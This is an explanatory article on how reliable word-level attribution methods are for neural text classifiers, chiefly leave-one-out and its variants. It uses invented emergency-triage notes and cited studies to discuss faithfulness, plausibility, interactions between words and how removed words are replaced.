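# Reliability of word-level attribution methods for text classifiers

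## What a word-level attribution claims and what makes it reliable

A text classifier is a model that takes a text and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of labels, such as "urgent" and "not urgent". Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions or billions of parameters, and nobody can tell from the parameters why a particular text received a particular label. Word-level attribution methods are meant to explain such predictions by giving each word in the text a number that should measure how much the word contributed to the prediction.

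Take an invented line from an emergency department, "Sudden chest pain, wife worried, no fever", and a classifier that gives the label "urgent" a probability of 0.94. An attribution method might return these scores, also invented:

| Sudden | chest | pain | wife | worried | no | fever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.06 | +0.31 | +0.12 | +0.01 | +0.09 | −0.02 | +0.03 |

A doctor who sees this table will conclude that "chest" mattered most, that the wife's worry mattered more than the suddenness of the pain, and that "no" counted weakly against urgency. The doctor will also expect the probability to drop by about 0.31 if "chest" were deleted, and by about 0.43 in total if "pain" were deleted too, and will take for granted that running the method again would produce the same numbers.

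All of these claims need checking, and the least secure is that the words' contributions add up to the prediction. A heatmap over words suggests that the prediction is a weighted combination of the words, as it would be in a linear model. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) points out that this is untrue of a neural model unless it computes a weighted sum.

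Attribution methods can disagree about how much a word matters, even for the same text and model. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports the scores that several methods gave to one synthetic triage note. The note opens with a woman arriving at the emergency department. She has been seizing for over five minutes, and her blood pressure is 68/40. The classifier put the probability that she needs immediate care at 0.968. Leave-one-out, which scores a word by how far the probability falls without it, gave "seizing" 0.20 and every other word at most 0.05, including 0.03 for "emergency". KernelSHAP, which estimates a word's average effect over many combinations of removed words, gave "seizing" 0.27 and "emergency" 0.22.

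### What the classifier returns

For each label the classifier first computes a raw score, often called a logit, which can be any real number. A function called softmax turns the raw scores z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(label k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The confidence p is the probability that the classifier assigns to the label it predicts. Its log-odds is ln(p / (1 − p)), which equals the difference between the two raw scores when there are only two labels.

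An attribution can explain any of these quantities, and the choice changes what a small score means. When a classifier is nearly certain, a large loss of evidence changes the probability only slightly. Delaunay gives the example of a triage note with two redundant danger signs. Removing one of them might lower the confidence from 0.989 to 0.943, a fall of 0.046 that a reader would overlook. On the log-odds scale, the same step goes from +4.5 to +2.8. A log-odds loss of that size would take a classifier that started at 0.5 down to about 0.15.

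An attribution also depends on which score the method explains. Most studies use the score of the top predicted label. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) also used the training loss, but calculating that requires the correct label, which a hospital classifying a new note doesn't have.

"Confidence" has a second, conflicting meaning. The five classifiers that Delaunay audited return a field called "confidence", which in four of them measures how concentrated the probabilities are. For probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, that field is 0.632. The fifth model uses another formula, which would give about 0.84. Neither figure is the chance that the prediction is right, and the top probability can also differ from that chance. On 300 synthetic triage notes, the smallest model's top probability averaged 0.783, but the model got only 63.7% of the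 notes right. The larger models got at least 97% right. An attribution in units of confidence therefore describes the classifier's output and doesn't show whether the patient is urgent.

### From tokens to words

A classifier works on tokens, which may be words or fragments of words. Tokenizers usually keep common words whole and split rare ones, so medical vocabulary is split more than most. "Photophobia" might become "photo" and "phobia". Even Delaunay's word-level lists split the blood pressure 68/40 into "68" and "40", with leave-one-out scores of 0.02 and 0.05.

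When a word is split into fragments, the rule for combining their scores can change how the word ranks. Suppose "photo" gets +0.30, "phobia" gets −0.10, and the unsplit word "fever" gets +0.25. Adding the fragment scores gives "photophobia" 0.20, which ranks it below "fever". Taking the maximum gives it 0.30, which ranks it above. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) and *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) add the scores, while *Learning to Explain* (2026) takes the maximum.

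For some methods, there is a good reason to add the scores of a word's fragments. SHAP (the family that includes KernelSHAP) and integrated gradients, which accumulates gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, both produce scores that sum to the difference between the classifier's outputs on the real and blank inputs. Adding fragment scores preserves that total, but taking their maximum does not. *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) uses this property to build sentence scores from token scores. It also describes a direct route for SHAP, which is to drop the whole unit at once. This takes less computation, because twelve words cut into twenty tokens have about a million combinations of present and absent tokens but only 4,096 combinations of words. For leave-one-out, the direct route is the only sensible one, since deleting "photo" from "photophobia" leaves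 the classifier with "phobia", which is a different medical complaint.

The rule for combining token scores has made little difference in tests so far. Delaunay scored 100 inputs at both the token and word levels, and the deletion test results differed by no more than 0.03 for every method. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) combined token scores over much longer units and found the same overall trend with sums and with maxima.

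Averages can hide problems with particular words, though. *Revisiting subword tokenization* (2024) found high scores on negative prefixes that reversed a word's sentiment. In a clinical word such as "afebrile", a reader would want to see the prefix's score, but summing the scores of a word's pieces hides it. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) reports the opposite problem. SHAP's own rules for rejoining fragments don't always match how the model processes the text, and scores sometimes end up on pieces of words.

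Some processing also changes what the scores mean. Several gradient methods produce one value for each dimension of a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. These values are usually either averaged, which keeps the sign, or combined by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which is never negative and so doesn't show whether a word pushed for or against the label. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) rescales each attribution so that the absolute scores sum to one. After that step, a score of 0.31 is a share of the total rather than a fall in probability.

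### Faithful, plausible, stable

People who call an attribution "good" may mean that it is faithful, plausible or stable. An attribution is faithful if it accurately reflects what the model used to reach its prediction, and plausible if a person would accept it as the reason for that prediction. It is stable if it changes little when someone reruns the method, retrains the model or rewords the text without altering its meaning. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticised researchers for conflating faithfulness with plausibility. The distinction is still used, and *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) organises its evaluation of hate-speech classifiers around it.

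Each property can hold while the other two fail. For example, if one hospital ward writes "pt" for "patient" and also treats the sickest people, a classifier may learn to use "pt" as a sign of urgency. An attribution that ranks "pt" highest is then faithful, but no clinician would accept it as a reason for urgency. It is also unstable, because a classifier retrained from a different random start may rely on another of the ward's writing habits, and a faithful method's attribution would change accordingly.

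Jacovi and Goldberg give a fictional example of a heatmap that is plausible but does not reflect how the classifier reached its answer. It highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users find the content words convincing, learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions. Because the highlights are random, a second run would pick different words.

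Stability is the easiest property to achieve on its own, but a stable method can still be useless. For example, a method that always gives the first word the highest score, the second word the next highest and so on will return the same list on every run and for every retrained model, and its scores will barely change when the text is reworded.

An odd-looking attribution can result from a fault in the model or in the attribution method. Feng and colleagues describe a 2017 question-answering model that was given the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The gradient scores ranked "Broncos" as the least important word. The model kept its answer and its confidence when that word was removed, so the low score was correct and the fault lay with the model. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, studied seven newer language models and found gradient scores that favoured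 "a" over adjectives like "gorgeous" in film reviews. They checked four such cases by keeping only the top-scored words and comparing the result with random sets of the same size. The top-scored words never did better than the random sets, so the fault lay with the method. A reader could not have told these two situations apart from the heatmaps alone.

### Why approval proves nothing about faithfulness

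Jacovi and Goldberg object to asking people whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge that would not need the explanation. People can judge only whether the highlighted words would be good reasons for the prediction, which is plausibility.

They extend the objection to gold labels that humans provide. An attribution method has to explain wrong predictions as well as right ones, and a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction may well consist of bad reasons. Their heatmap example also rules out user performance as a test. Some measures have the human preference built in. The "purity" score in *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022) counts stopwords and punctuation among the top words as contamination. The standard stopword list it uses includes "no" and "not", which a triage classifier needs to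 take into account.

Plausibility appears to be a poor guide to faithfulness. Basu and Chakraborty tested three language models on a task where annotators had marked the words that justified each label. For every model, the correlation between overlap with the annotators' words and success against random words was below 0.04 in absolute value. With about 400 examples per model, the study could have missed a true correlation under roughly 0.14, so a weak link remains possible, but it would be too weak to rely on.

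### Why there is normally no correct answer to compare with

A linear model has a correct attribution that anyone can compute. For example, *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy model with four features that adds 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, respectively, when they are present. When all four are present, those numbers are their contributions.

Another of their toy models outputs 0.7 if either of the first two features is present, plus 0.3 if either of the last two is. When all four are present, removing only one of the first two changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives each of them 0. Removing both lowers the output by 0.7, which SHAP's averaging would split equally, giving each 0.35. Both results are calculated correctly, but they measure different things, and "contribution" could mean either. Neural classifiers contain many such interactions, so this ambiguity would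 remain even if we could see inside them.

Researchers therefore test attributions through their consequences, and every such test borrows an assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg found three behind the literature they surveyed:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently then counts as unfaithful.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Attributions should then survive a harmless rewording.
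- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent. Tests that delete the highest-scored words depend on this one.

The toy model with interchangeable features violates the last assumption, and the first is also doubtful. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that equally accurate models can differ arbitrarily in their internal workings, so contradictory attributions may each be faithful to their own model. This seems right, because when several cues in the training notes predict the label equally well, two training runs can settle on different ones.

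Madsen and colleagues, who work at Guide Labs and were presenting the company's own model, also offer a testable definition of faithfulness. An attribution is faithful if its scores predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone changes the input, and if training prepared the model for that kind of change. By this standard, the score of 0.31 on "chest" is faithful only if the probability falls by about 0.31 when the word is removed and the classifier saw notes with missing words during training. An ordinary classifier usually has not seen such notes, so the measured fall may reflect its reaction to an unfamiliar input.

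Jacovi and Goldberg did not expect any method to be perfectly faithful. An attribution approximates a far more complicated computation and must lose some information, so a determined critic will always find a counterexample. They called strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and argued for measuring the degree of faithfulness for a given model, task and kind of input instead.

### Who relies on the scores

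Faithfulness matters more than almost anything else to developers who use attributions to debug classifiers. An implausible word at the top of the list may point to the bug. Faithfulness is just as important to people looking for spurious cues, which are features that predict the label in the data without being a legitimate reason for it. The study of recommendation letters used SHAP to find words that reveal a candidate's gender. If the scores identify the wrong words, an editor will neutralise those and leave the real cues in place.

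For a clinician, by contrast, an attribution works by persuasion. Edin and colleagues describe a physician who is confident that a patient has influenza while a model predicts meningitis. Without an explanation, she may dismiss the prediction as an error. If "fever" and "stiff neck" are highlighted, she may reconsider, which is the tool's purpose if those words drove the prediction. But the same two words would persuade her just as well if the model had in fact responded to the ward's note template. Jacovi and Goldberg raise this worry about a judge who consults a prediction of reoffending and believes that the explanation shows the model's reasoning. They wrote that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for such a user.

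## Leave-one-out: removing one word at a time

Leave-one-out deletes a word, runs the classifier again and records how far the confidence falls. Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, write the score of word i as

g(i) = f(y | x) − f(y | x without i)

where x is the text, y is the label that the classifier predicts for the full text, and f(y | x) is the probability of that label.

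The invented triage line "Sudden chest pain, wife worried, no fever" had a confidence of 0.94. If the classifier returns 0.63 for the line without "chest", then "chest" scores 0.31. If it returns 0.96 for the line without "no", then "no" scores −0.02, because removing it raises the confidence. All of these confidences are for the same label y, even if the classifier would give a shortened line a different label. Scoring a text of n words takes n + 1 runs, one for the full text and one for each removed word.

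The method needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on a model whose parameters are secret. It also uses no random sampling, so a second run on the same classifier gives the same scores. Each score correctly measures how the classifier responds to one edit, but that response is hard to interpret.

### The original experiments

The usual reference for the method is *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* by Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016). They erased single dimensions of word vectors, hidden units inside the network, and whole words. Their word score was not a plain difference in confidence. They took the loss on the correct label, −ln p, and measured its relative change:

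importance = (loss without the word − loss with it) / loss with it

They then averaged this over all the test texts that contained the word. (The formula printed in the paper subtracts in the opposite order, which would cap every score at 1. The paper's tables go up to 104, so they must follow the order given here.)

Li and colleagues trained three networks to label sentences from film reviews, using five labels from very negative to very positive. The first was a standard recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word. The second was an LSTM, which adds gates that control what the network retains, and the third was a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the sentence in both directions. The networks labelled 45.3%, 50.1% and 52.6% of the sentences correctly. Erasing "greatest" gave scores of 0.74, 5.59 and 9.46, and erasing "masterpiece" gave 3.3, 32 and 104. Li and colleagues suggested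 that the gates help a network focus on words that carry sentiment.

Dividing by the original loss makes this hard to judge. A fall in confidence from 0.999 to 0.90 gives a score of 104, while a fall of about the same size, from 0.80 to 0.70, gives 0.6. A network that was more confident to begin with would therefore get much higher scores, even if it depended no more on any word.

Their negative scores are easier to interpret. A score of −1 would mean that deleting the word removed the loss entirely. "Bonehead" scored −0.82 in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", and "skip" scored −0.83 in a review that urged readers to skip work to see the film. In both cases, a usually negative word misled the bidirectional LSTM about a positive review. Other errors came from irony, "should be" constructions and sentences that praise one thing while criticizing the rest. A developer can find such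 errors this way, but only in texts whose correct label is known.

### Which quantity to subtract

Later work has used several scales. For example, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, remove passages from the material given to a language model and measure the fall in the log-probability of its response. The choice of scale can reverse a comparison between two texts, as these two falls in confidence show:

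| Scale | 0.99 to 0.95 | 0.60 to 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Log-probability | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Log-odds | 1.65 | 0.41 |
| Relative change in loss | 4.10 | 0.36 |

Within one text, all four scales rank the words identically, because the starting confidence is the same for every word and a lower confidence after removal means a higher score on every scale.

The probability and log-odds scales can disagree about which word matters more when the words come from different texts. Suppose the first fall comes from deleting "seizing" in one note and the second from deleting "dizzy" in another. "Dizzy" matters more on the probability scale, but "seizing" matters about four times as much on the log-odds scale. In an average over a thousand notes, those where the classifier is nearly certain contribute little on the probability scale but can dominate on the log-odds scale. Log-probability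 behaves like probability when the classifier is nearly certain.

Log-odds seems the better choice for listing the words that matter most across a hospital's notes, because probability understates the effect of words in the notes where the classifier is surest. Probability is easier to explain to a doctor looking at a single note, and there it ranks the words in the same order as log-odds.

Wallace and colleagues call the change in the class score equivalent to the change in confidence, but this is not true if the class score is the raw score that goes into the softmax. Suppose the raw scores are 4 for "urgent" and 1 for "not urgent", which gives a confidence of 0.953 in "urgent". If deleting a word lowers them to 3 and −1, the raw score for "urgent" falls by 1, but the confidence rises to 0.982. The word's importance would be positive on one measure and negative on the other.

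### One occurrence, every occurrence, or a phrase

When a word appears more than once, leave-one-out can delete either one occurrence or all of them. In the phrase "no fever, no rash, no neck stiffness", deleting one "no" changes one symptom from absent to present, while deleting all three changes every symptom. These deletions test different things about the classifier, so researchers should specify which one they used to compute the score for "no".

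In *Explainability of machine learning approaches in forensic linguistics*, Roemling, Scherrer and Miletić (2024) trained classifiers to guess where the writer of a German-language social media post came from. They deleted every occurrence of a word at once, whereas the method they adapted deletes one occurrence at a time and keeps the largest effect. Their posts averaged 11.5 tokens, so repeated words were probably rare and the choice can't have mattered much, but it could matter a great deal in a long clinical note.

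Their study also shows how to turn scores for single texts into a word list for a whole classifier. They kept the five highest-scored words in each correctly classified post, discarded words that appeared for more than one region or in only one post, and averaged the scores of the rest. About 14% of the top words were place names or related terms such as "Zürich". The list for Switzerland included French words like "pourquoi", since part of the country speaks French. This is useful to know about a classifier meant to recognise dialect, but the procedure skips every post that the classifier got wrong, which was more than half of them with five regions. Roemling and colleagues acknowledge that forensic work needs to examine false predictions and hard cases.

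The unit can also be larger than a word. Deleting "chest pain" measures the effect of the whole phrase, which deleting "chest" and "pain" separately does not, and a clinician would more naturally ask about the phrase. But this creates many candidates, since a 1,000-word note contains 2,997 runs of one to three consecutive words and 500,500 runs of any length. The unit should not be smaller than a word, as the "photophobia" example showed.

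### Repeated findings and words that need each other

Leave-one-out can go badly wrong when the effect of one word depends on another. The toy model from Edin and colleagues, in which either of two features is enough, is the simplest case. Write it as

output = 0.7 × (x1 OR x2) + 0.3 × (x3 OR x4)

where each x is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. Now take the note "Seizure at home, now febrile. Impression: convulsion with fever." Let x1 and x2 stand for "seizure" and "convulsion", and x3 and x4 for "febrile" and "fever". Together the four words carry the whole output of 1, but each of them scores 0, because the other wording of the same finding is still there.

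Replacing OR with AND produces the opposite problem. Suppose the classifier scores the note "Stiff neck, purple rash" by adding 0.7 only if both "stiff" and "neck" are present, and 0.3 only if both "purple" and "rash" are. Deleting either "stiff" or "neck" lowers the output by 0.7, and deleting either "purple" or "rash" lowers it by 0.3. The four words' scores therefore sum to 2, although the output is 1. A reader who adds up the scores will expect the output to fall by 1.4 when "stiff neck" is deleted, but it falls by only 0.7.

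| Words deleted | Fall with OR | Fall with AND |
|---|---|---|
| x1 only | 0 | 0.7 |
| x1 and x2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| x1 and x3 | 0 | 1.0 |
| All four | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Deleting two words together shows which case applies. If the score falls by more than the sum of the falls from deleting each word alone, the words are redundant. If it falls by less, their effect depends on both being present. For "seizure" and "convulsion" the difference is 0.7 − 0 = +0.7, and for "stiff" and "neck" it is 0.7 − 1.4 = −0.7. Testing every pair in a 1,000-word note would require 499,500 such deletions.

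Statisticians face the same problem when they compare a regression with and without one variable. *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (2024) notes that this comparison underestimates the contribution of a variable that overlaps with others. It proposes searching for the sets of other variables that make the contribution smallest and largest. In the toy notes, this search shows that "seizure" contributes nothing when "convulsion" is present and 0.7 when it is absent, while "stiff" contributes 0.7 when "neck" is present and nothing when it is absent. Leave-one-out measures a word's contribution only when every other word is present, whereas Shapley values average it over many combinations of the other words.

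Neural networks can behave like these toy examples. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) optimised two input features until either one alone gave a network the same output as both together, so that removing one had no effect. It argues that an attribution should give the two features equal credit. Scores can also shift in ordinary inputs that weren't constructed for this purpose. Feng and colleagues applied leave-one-out to a question about which company had won a free advertisement. At one step "advertisement" was the most important word, but it became the least important after they deleted the word with the lowest score. They used a question-answering model from 2018, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current models. A word's score will still depend on the other words present, unless the model simply adds up the contributions of individual words.

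One way around the problem is to look for the smallest set of words whose deletion changes the label, instead of scoring single words. If the classifier in the toy notes needs an output of at least 0.5 to label a note "urgent", the smallest set in the seizure note is "seizure" and "convulsion" together, and in the stiff-neck note it is either "stiff" or "neck" alone. Li and colleagues tried this on hotel reviews that averaged 120 words. Checking every combination was impossible, so they trained a second model to choose the deletions and rewarded it for changing the label with as few words as possible. In the examples they print, it often deleted phrases about the aspect being rated, such as the rooms or the service. With a bidirectional LSTM, it had to delete more words than with a network with attention, and it sometimes deleted passages about other aspects. They counted this against the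 LSTM, which was already a weak classifier that got between 30% and 51% of the ratings right. The few reviews they print are not enough to show whether the second model found the smallest sets.

A high score shows that a trained classifier relies on a feature, but the task may not require that feature. When Li and colleagues erased dimensions of a common set of word vectors, dimension 31 dominated almost every task. After they removed it and retrained, dimension 26 became dominant. With both removed, the retrained networks performed as well as before. The same could happen if a hospital removed "pt" from its classifier's training notes.

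### Replacing confidence with nearest neighbours

Wallace and colleagues thought the weak point of leave-one-out was its reliance on the model's confidence. Neural networks often assign high confidence to meaningless text, so deleting a word that carried the evidence may not lower the confidence. The researchers still removed one word at a time, but measured the effect on something other than confidence.

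After training, the method passes every training example through the network and stores the internal representation at each layer. For a new text, it finds the 75 closest stored examples at each layer and calculates the share that belong to the predicted class, called conformity. A word's score is the fall in conformity when that word is deleted. Predicting labels from the neighbours barely reduced accuracy, from 86.7% to 86.6% for an LSTM on film reviews, and from 81.2% to 81.0% on natural language inference, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

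The conformity scores were concentrated on fewer words. A word counted as highlighted if its share of the sentence's total score passed a threshold of 0.05. Review sentences averaged 20.23 words, of which conformity highlighted 3.65, ordinary leave-one-out 5.79 and a gradient method 5.32. Wallace and colleagues also took 66 positive reviews containing "great", replaced it with a word such as "wonderful", and put "terribly" in front. Ordinary leave-one-out gave "terribly" an average rank of 1.68, where 1 is the most negative word. Conformity gave it an average of 7.9, which fits the meaning of "terribly wonderful" much better.

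This is evidence of plausibility. If removing "terribly" raises the original classifier's confidence, a negative score correctly describes that classifier, however odd it looks. The conformity score describes a different classifier, one that votes among neighbours, so a hospital that runs the original would be reading an explanation of a model it doesn't use.

Their inference experiment comes closer to a test of faithfulness. Some words in that dataset give away the label because the people who wrote the sentences fell into habits, such as using "nobody" in contradictions. If a model relies on such words, a good attribution should rank them near the top. Both methods always put "nobody" first. Conformity gave "no" an average rank of 2.53 and "cat" 1.42, while ordinary leave-one-out gave them 5.74 and 3.62. This favours conformity if the network did rely on these words, which is likely, though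 the ranks alone can't establish it.

Correcting the confidence directly with temperature scaling did not help, and the highlights looked much the same as before. Temperature scaling divides the raw scores by a constant so that the average confidence matches the accuracy. Because it treats the full text and the shortened text alike, it does little to separate the important words from the rest. Conformity also does not help when a text repeats the same evidence. When a review expressed its sentiment in four different ways, sometimes no word received a significant score, because the other three expressions kept the neighbours the same.

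These networks date from 2018, and more recent uses of leave-one-out still rely on the model's own output. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026), for example, uses falls in log-probability to decide whether a language model drew on a supplied passage or on what it had learned in training. It sets negative scores to zero, divides each remaining score by their total, and credits a passage that gets at least an equal share. If no passage has a positive score, it attributes everything to the model's training. Two passages that state the same fact could produce this result even if the model took the answer from them.

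### The cost of a long note, and how to reduce it

A 1,000-word note needs 1,001 runs. At 10 milliseconds per run, that takes about ten seconds, which a doctor might tolerate for one patient. An audit of 10,000 such notes would take nearly 28 hours, though running many shortened copies in parallel reduces the wait. Each run takes far more computation with a large language model than with a small classifier.

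Most recent work on approximating leave-one-out with less computation concerns language models and scores sentences, paragraphs or other passages of the supplied text. None of the figures below come from word scores for a classifier. Liu and colleagues combined several shortcuts for models of about 70 billion parameters that answer questions from documents.

- **Reusing computation.** In a model that reads from left to right, the internal results for early passages don't depend on later ones. A run that deletes the thirtieth passage can reuse the work on the first 29. This should halve the computation, and in practice it made the process about 1.6 times faster. It can't help with classifiers in which every token's representation draws on the words to both sides.
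- **Starting with larger units.** They delete whole paragraphs first, keep the ones with the highest scores, and score sentences only within those. On one question-answering dataset, a paragraph's score had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores.
- **Using a smaller model.** They calculate the scores with a smaller model from the same family, which evaluates the large model's response. For a model with 8 billion parameters the correlation with the large model's scores was 0.94, and for one with 1 billion it was 0.88.

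Together these made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, and the results were closer to the exact scores than those of the earlier methods tested.

For a 1,000-word note made up of 50 sentences of 20 words, scoring the sentences first would take 51 runs. Keeping the best five sentences and scoring their words would take another 101, including one run on the shortened note as a new starting point. The total would be 152 runs instead of 1,001. But the shortcut assumes that a group's score is close to the sum of its parts, which isn't true in the toy notes. If the history and the impression both mention the seizure, both sentences score zero and the procedure may discard them. The correlation of 0.97 suggests that sentences within a paragraph seldom duplicated each other in the Wikipedia documents that Liu and colleagues used, but clinical notes often state a finding in the body and again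 in the summary.

Relying on the smaller model's scores is also risky for classifiers. Madsen and colleagues argued that equally accurate models can work in different ways. A hospital would therefore need to compare the small model's scores with exact ones on a sample of its own notes.

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) replaces deletion with a number for each token, ranging from 0, where the token is fully present, to 1, where it is excluded from the model's attention. The output is then a smooth function of these numbers, and a Taylor expansion around the full text approximates the effect of raising one token's number to 1. A single gradient calculation gives the linear term for every token. The method uses random combinations of the numbers to estimate the higher-order terms, which capture the curvature that a gradient misses.

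Their theorem applies if the higher terms shrink fast enough, a condition they call stability. The number of model evaluations needed for an error of about ε then grows in proportion to √ln(1/ε) / ε, regardless of the length of the text. They also prove that no method with the same kind of access can do better by more than a constant factor. Ignoring that constant, an ε of 0.01 requires about 215 evaluations. Each evaluation takes more computation than an ordinary run because it also calculates derivatives, and the method needs access to the model's internals.

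Liaw and colleagues gave a language model with 1 billion parameters twelve short passages, one of which contained the answer to a question. They scored that passage exactly and estimated the scores of the other eleven. The higher-order terms shrank over the four orders they measured, as stability requires. They describe the experiments as "extremely minimal" and note that with only twelve passages, it may be faster to delete each one in turn.

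## What to put in place of a removed word

Every leave-one-out score depends on how the classifier handles a text with a word removed. Such a text may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the classifier's training data. The classifier's confidence may then fall because the word mattered or because removing it made the text unusual, and the score doesn't separate the two.

*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from film reviews. A classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun." a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token, the filler that makes texts in a batch equally long, lowered the probability to 0.890. The comma therefore scores 0.089, about as much as "worried" in the invented triage line.

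The error can also depend on the label. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, imagine a sentiment classifier that treats ungrammatical text as negative. Deleting almost any word from "It's a masterpiece." would lower the classifier's confidence, so almost every word would get a large score, whatever it meant. Words in a negative review would get scores near zero, again whatever they meant, because deleting them would change the confidence very little. A follow-up, *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021), describes this as a likely difficulty for text in particular, because language models have become more sensitive to syntax.

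### What the classifier receives

Suppose we want to remove "pain" from "Sudden chest pain, wife worried, no fever". These are the usual options:

| Method | Input to the classifier |
|---|---|
| Deletion | "Sudden chest, wife worried, no fever", with all later words moved up |
| Mask token | The full line, with "pain" replaced by the token that stood for hidden words during pretraining |
| Unknown-word token | The full line, with "pain" replaced by the token for items outside the vocabulary |
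| Zero vector | The full line, with the embedding of "pain" set to zeros |
| Substitute from a language model | "Sudden chest tightness, wife worried, no fever" |

Deletion looks clumsy here, but deleting "chest" would leave "Sudden pain", an ordinary phrase. Deleting "no" leaves "wife worried, fever", which is fluent but means the opposite, so the deletion score of "no" measures the effect of saying that the patient had a fever. A mask token leaves open whether there was a fever, which is closer to what most people mean by removing a word.

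A weakness of the mask token is that training a classifier on labelled texts usually involves no masks, although many classifiers start from a language model that learned to fill in masked words. Kim and colleagues left the mask token out of their comparison for this reason.

### Averaging over likely substitutes

Kim and colleagues and Harbecke and Alt proposed nearly the same remedy. They fill the gap with every word that might plausibly stand there and average the classifier's predictions:

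f(y | x without i) ≈ Σ_w q(w | x without i) × f(y | x with w in position i)

Here q is the probability that a language model gives to word w in the gap. Both groups used BERT, a 2018 model that predicts hidden words from the text on either side. Harbecke and Alt call their method occlusion with language modelling and subtract the average from the original probability:

score(i) = f(y | x) − Σ_w q(w | x without i) × f(y | x with w in position i)

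Kim and colleagues call theirs input marginalization. They convert both quantities to log-odds, with base-2 logarithms, before subtracting.

In the comma example, BERT gave "a" a probability of 0.009 and "not" a probability of 0.002. The classifier's output was 0.977 with "a" in the gap and 0.457 with "not". If the comma accounted for all the remaining probability, the average output would be 0.978 and the comma would score 0.001 on the probability scale, instead of 0.089.

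The method takes a lot of computation because BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens and each candidate replacement needs its own run of the classifier. Kim and colleagues kept only candidates with a probability above 0.00001, which left an average of 791 per position and gave scores that correlated at 0.9999 with the full calculation. A threshold of 0.001 left 33 candidates and gave a correlation of 0.993. At 10 milliseconds per run, a 1,000-word note would take over two hours with the first threshold and five and a half minutes with the second, compared with ten seconds for plain leave-one-out.

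The scores also depend on the language model that supplies the replacement words. When Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews, the score of "film" in one review fell from 0.256 to 0.007, and that of "movie" fell from 0.631 to 0.321. The new scores look more sensible, but the classifier hadn't changed. A hospital using this method on its notes would need a language model trained on its own staff's notes.

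Substitutes also bring in new meaning. Harbecke and Alt sampled 100 replacements for "forced" in the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending". The classifier's probability that the review was negative stayed close to 1 with "cold" but fell below 0.001 with "beautiful" or "warm". Their method gave "forced" a high score, while deleting the word or replacing it with the unknown-word token did not. The score measures how "forced" compares with other words that could have opened the sentence, so it partly reflects the positive meaning of "beautiful", a word that isn't in the review.

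Harbecke and Alt correlated their scores with deletion scores sentence by sentence on three tasks. The average correlation was 0.60 for natural language inference, 0.52 for film reviews and 0.25 for judging whether sentences are grammatical. The last is probably lowest because deleting a word can change whether a sentence is grammatical. On all three tasks, their scores correlated slightly less with scores from replacing words with the unknown-word token.

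### When the substitute restores the word

A good language model will often guess the removed word, and then the removal removes nothing. "Pain" is an easy guess after "Sudden chest". Suppose the language model and the classifier return these invented numbers:

| Word in the gap | Probability of the word | Confidence in "urgent" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| pain | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.846 |
| tightness | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.065 |
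| cold | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.012 |

The average is 0.923, so "pain" scores 0.017. Deleting it gave 0.12.

No classifier could have given "pain" a high score here. If the original word has probability q, the average confidence across candidates is at least q times the original confidence, even if every other candidate brings the confidence down to zero. The score therefore can't exceed (1 − q) × f(y | x), which is 0.094 here. The limit is looser on the log-odds scale, because a small fall from near-certainty can still be a large change in log-odds.

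Excluding the original word from the possible replacements doesn't solve the problem. In the example, it would raise the score to 0.169, but all of that comes from two words to which the language model gave low probability. And if "tightness" had been the most likely replacement, it would have restored the original meaning.

In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) measured how often BERT's first guess for a removed token was that same token. The rate was 49% in film reviews, 59% in inference examples and 65% in a reading task with about 299 tokens per text. When BERT guessed correctly, it gave the token an average probability of 0.81 to 0.86. In "a good stepping stone", it gave "stepping" a probability of 0.979 and "stone" 0.976, so both words received attribution scores close to zero. The scores stayed close to zero when Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's weights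 three times. Words should be even easier to guess in a long clinical note that repeats its findings.

### Do realistic substitutes give better attributions?

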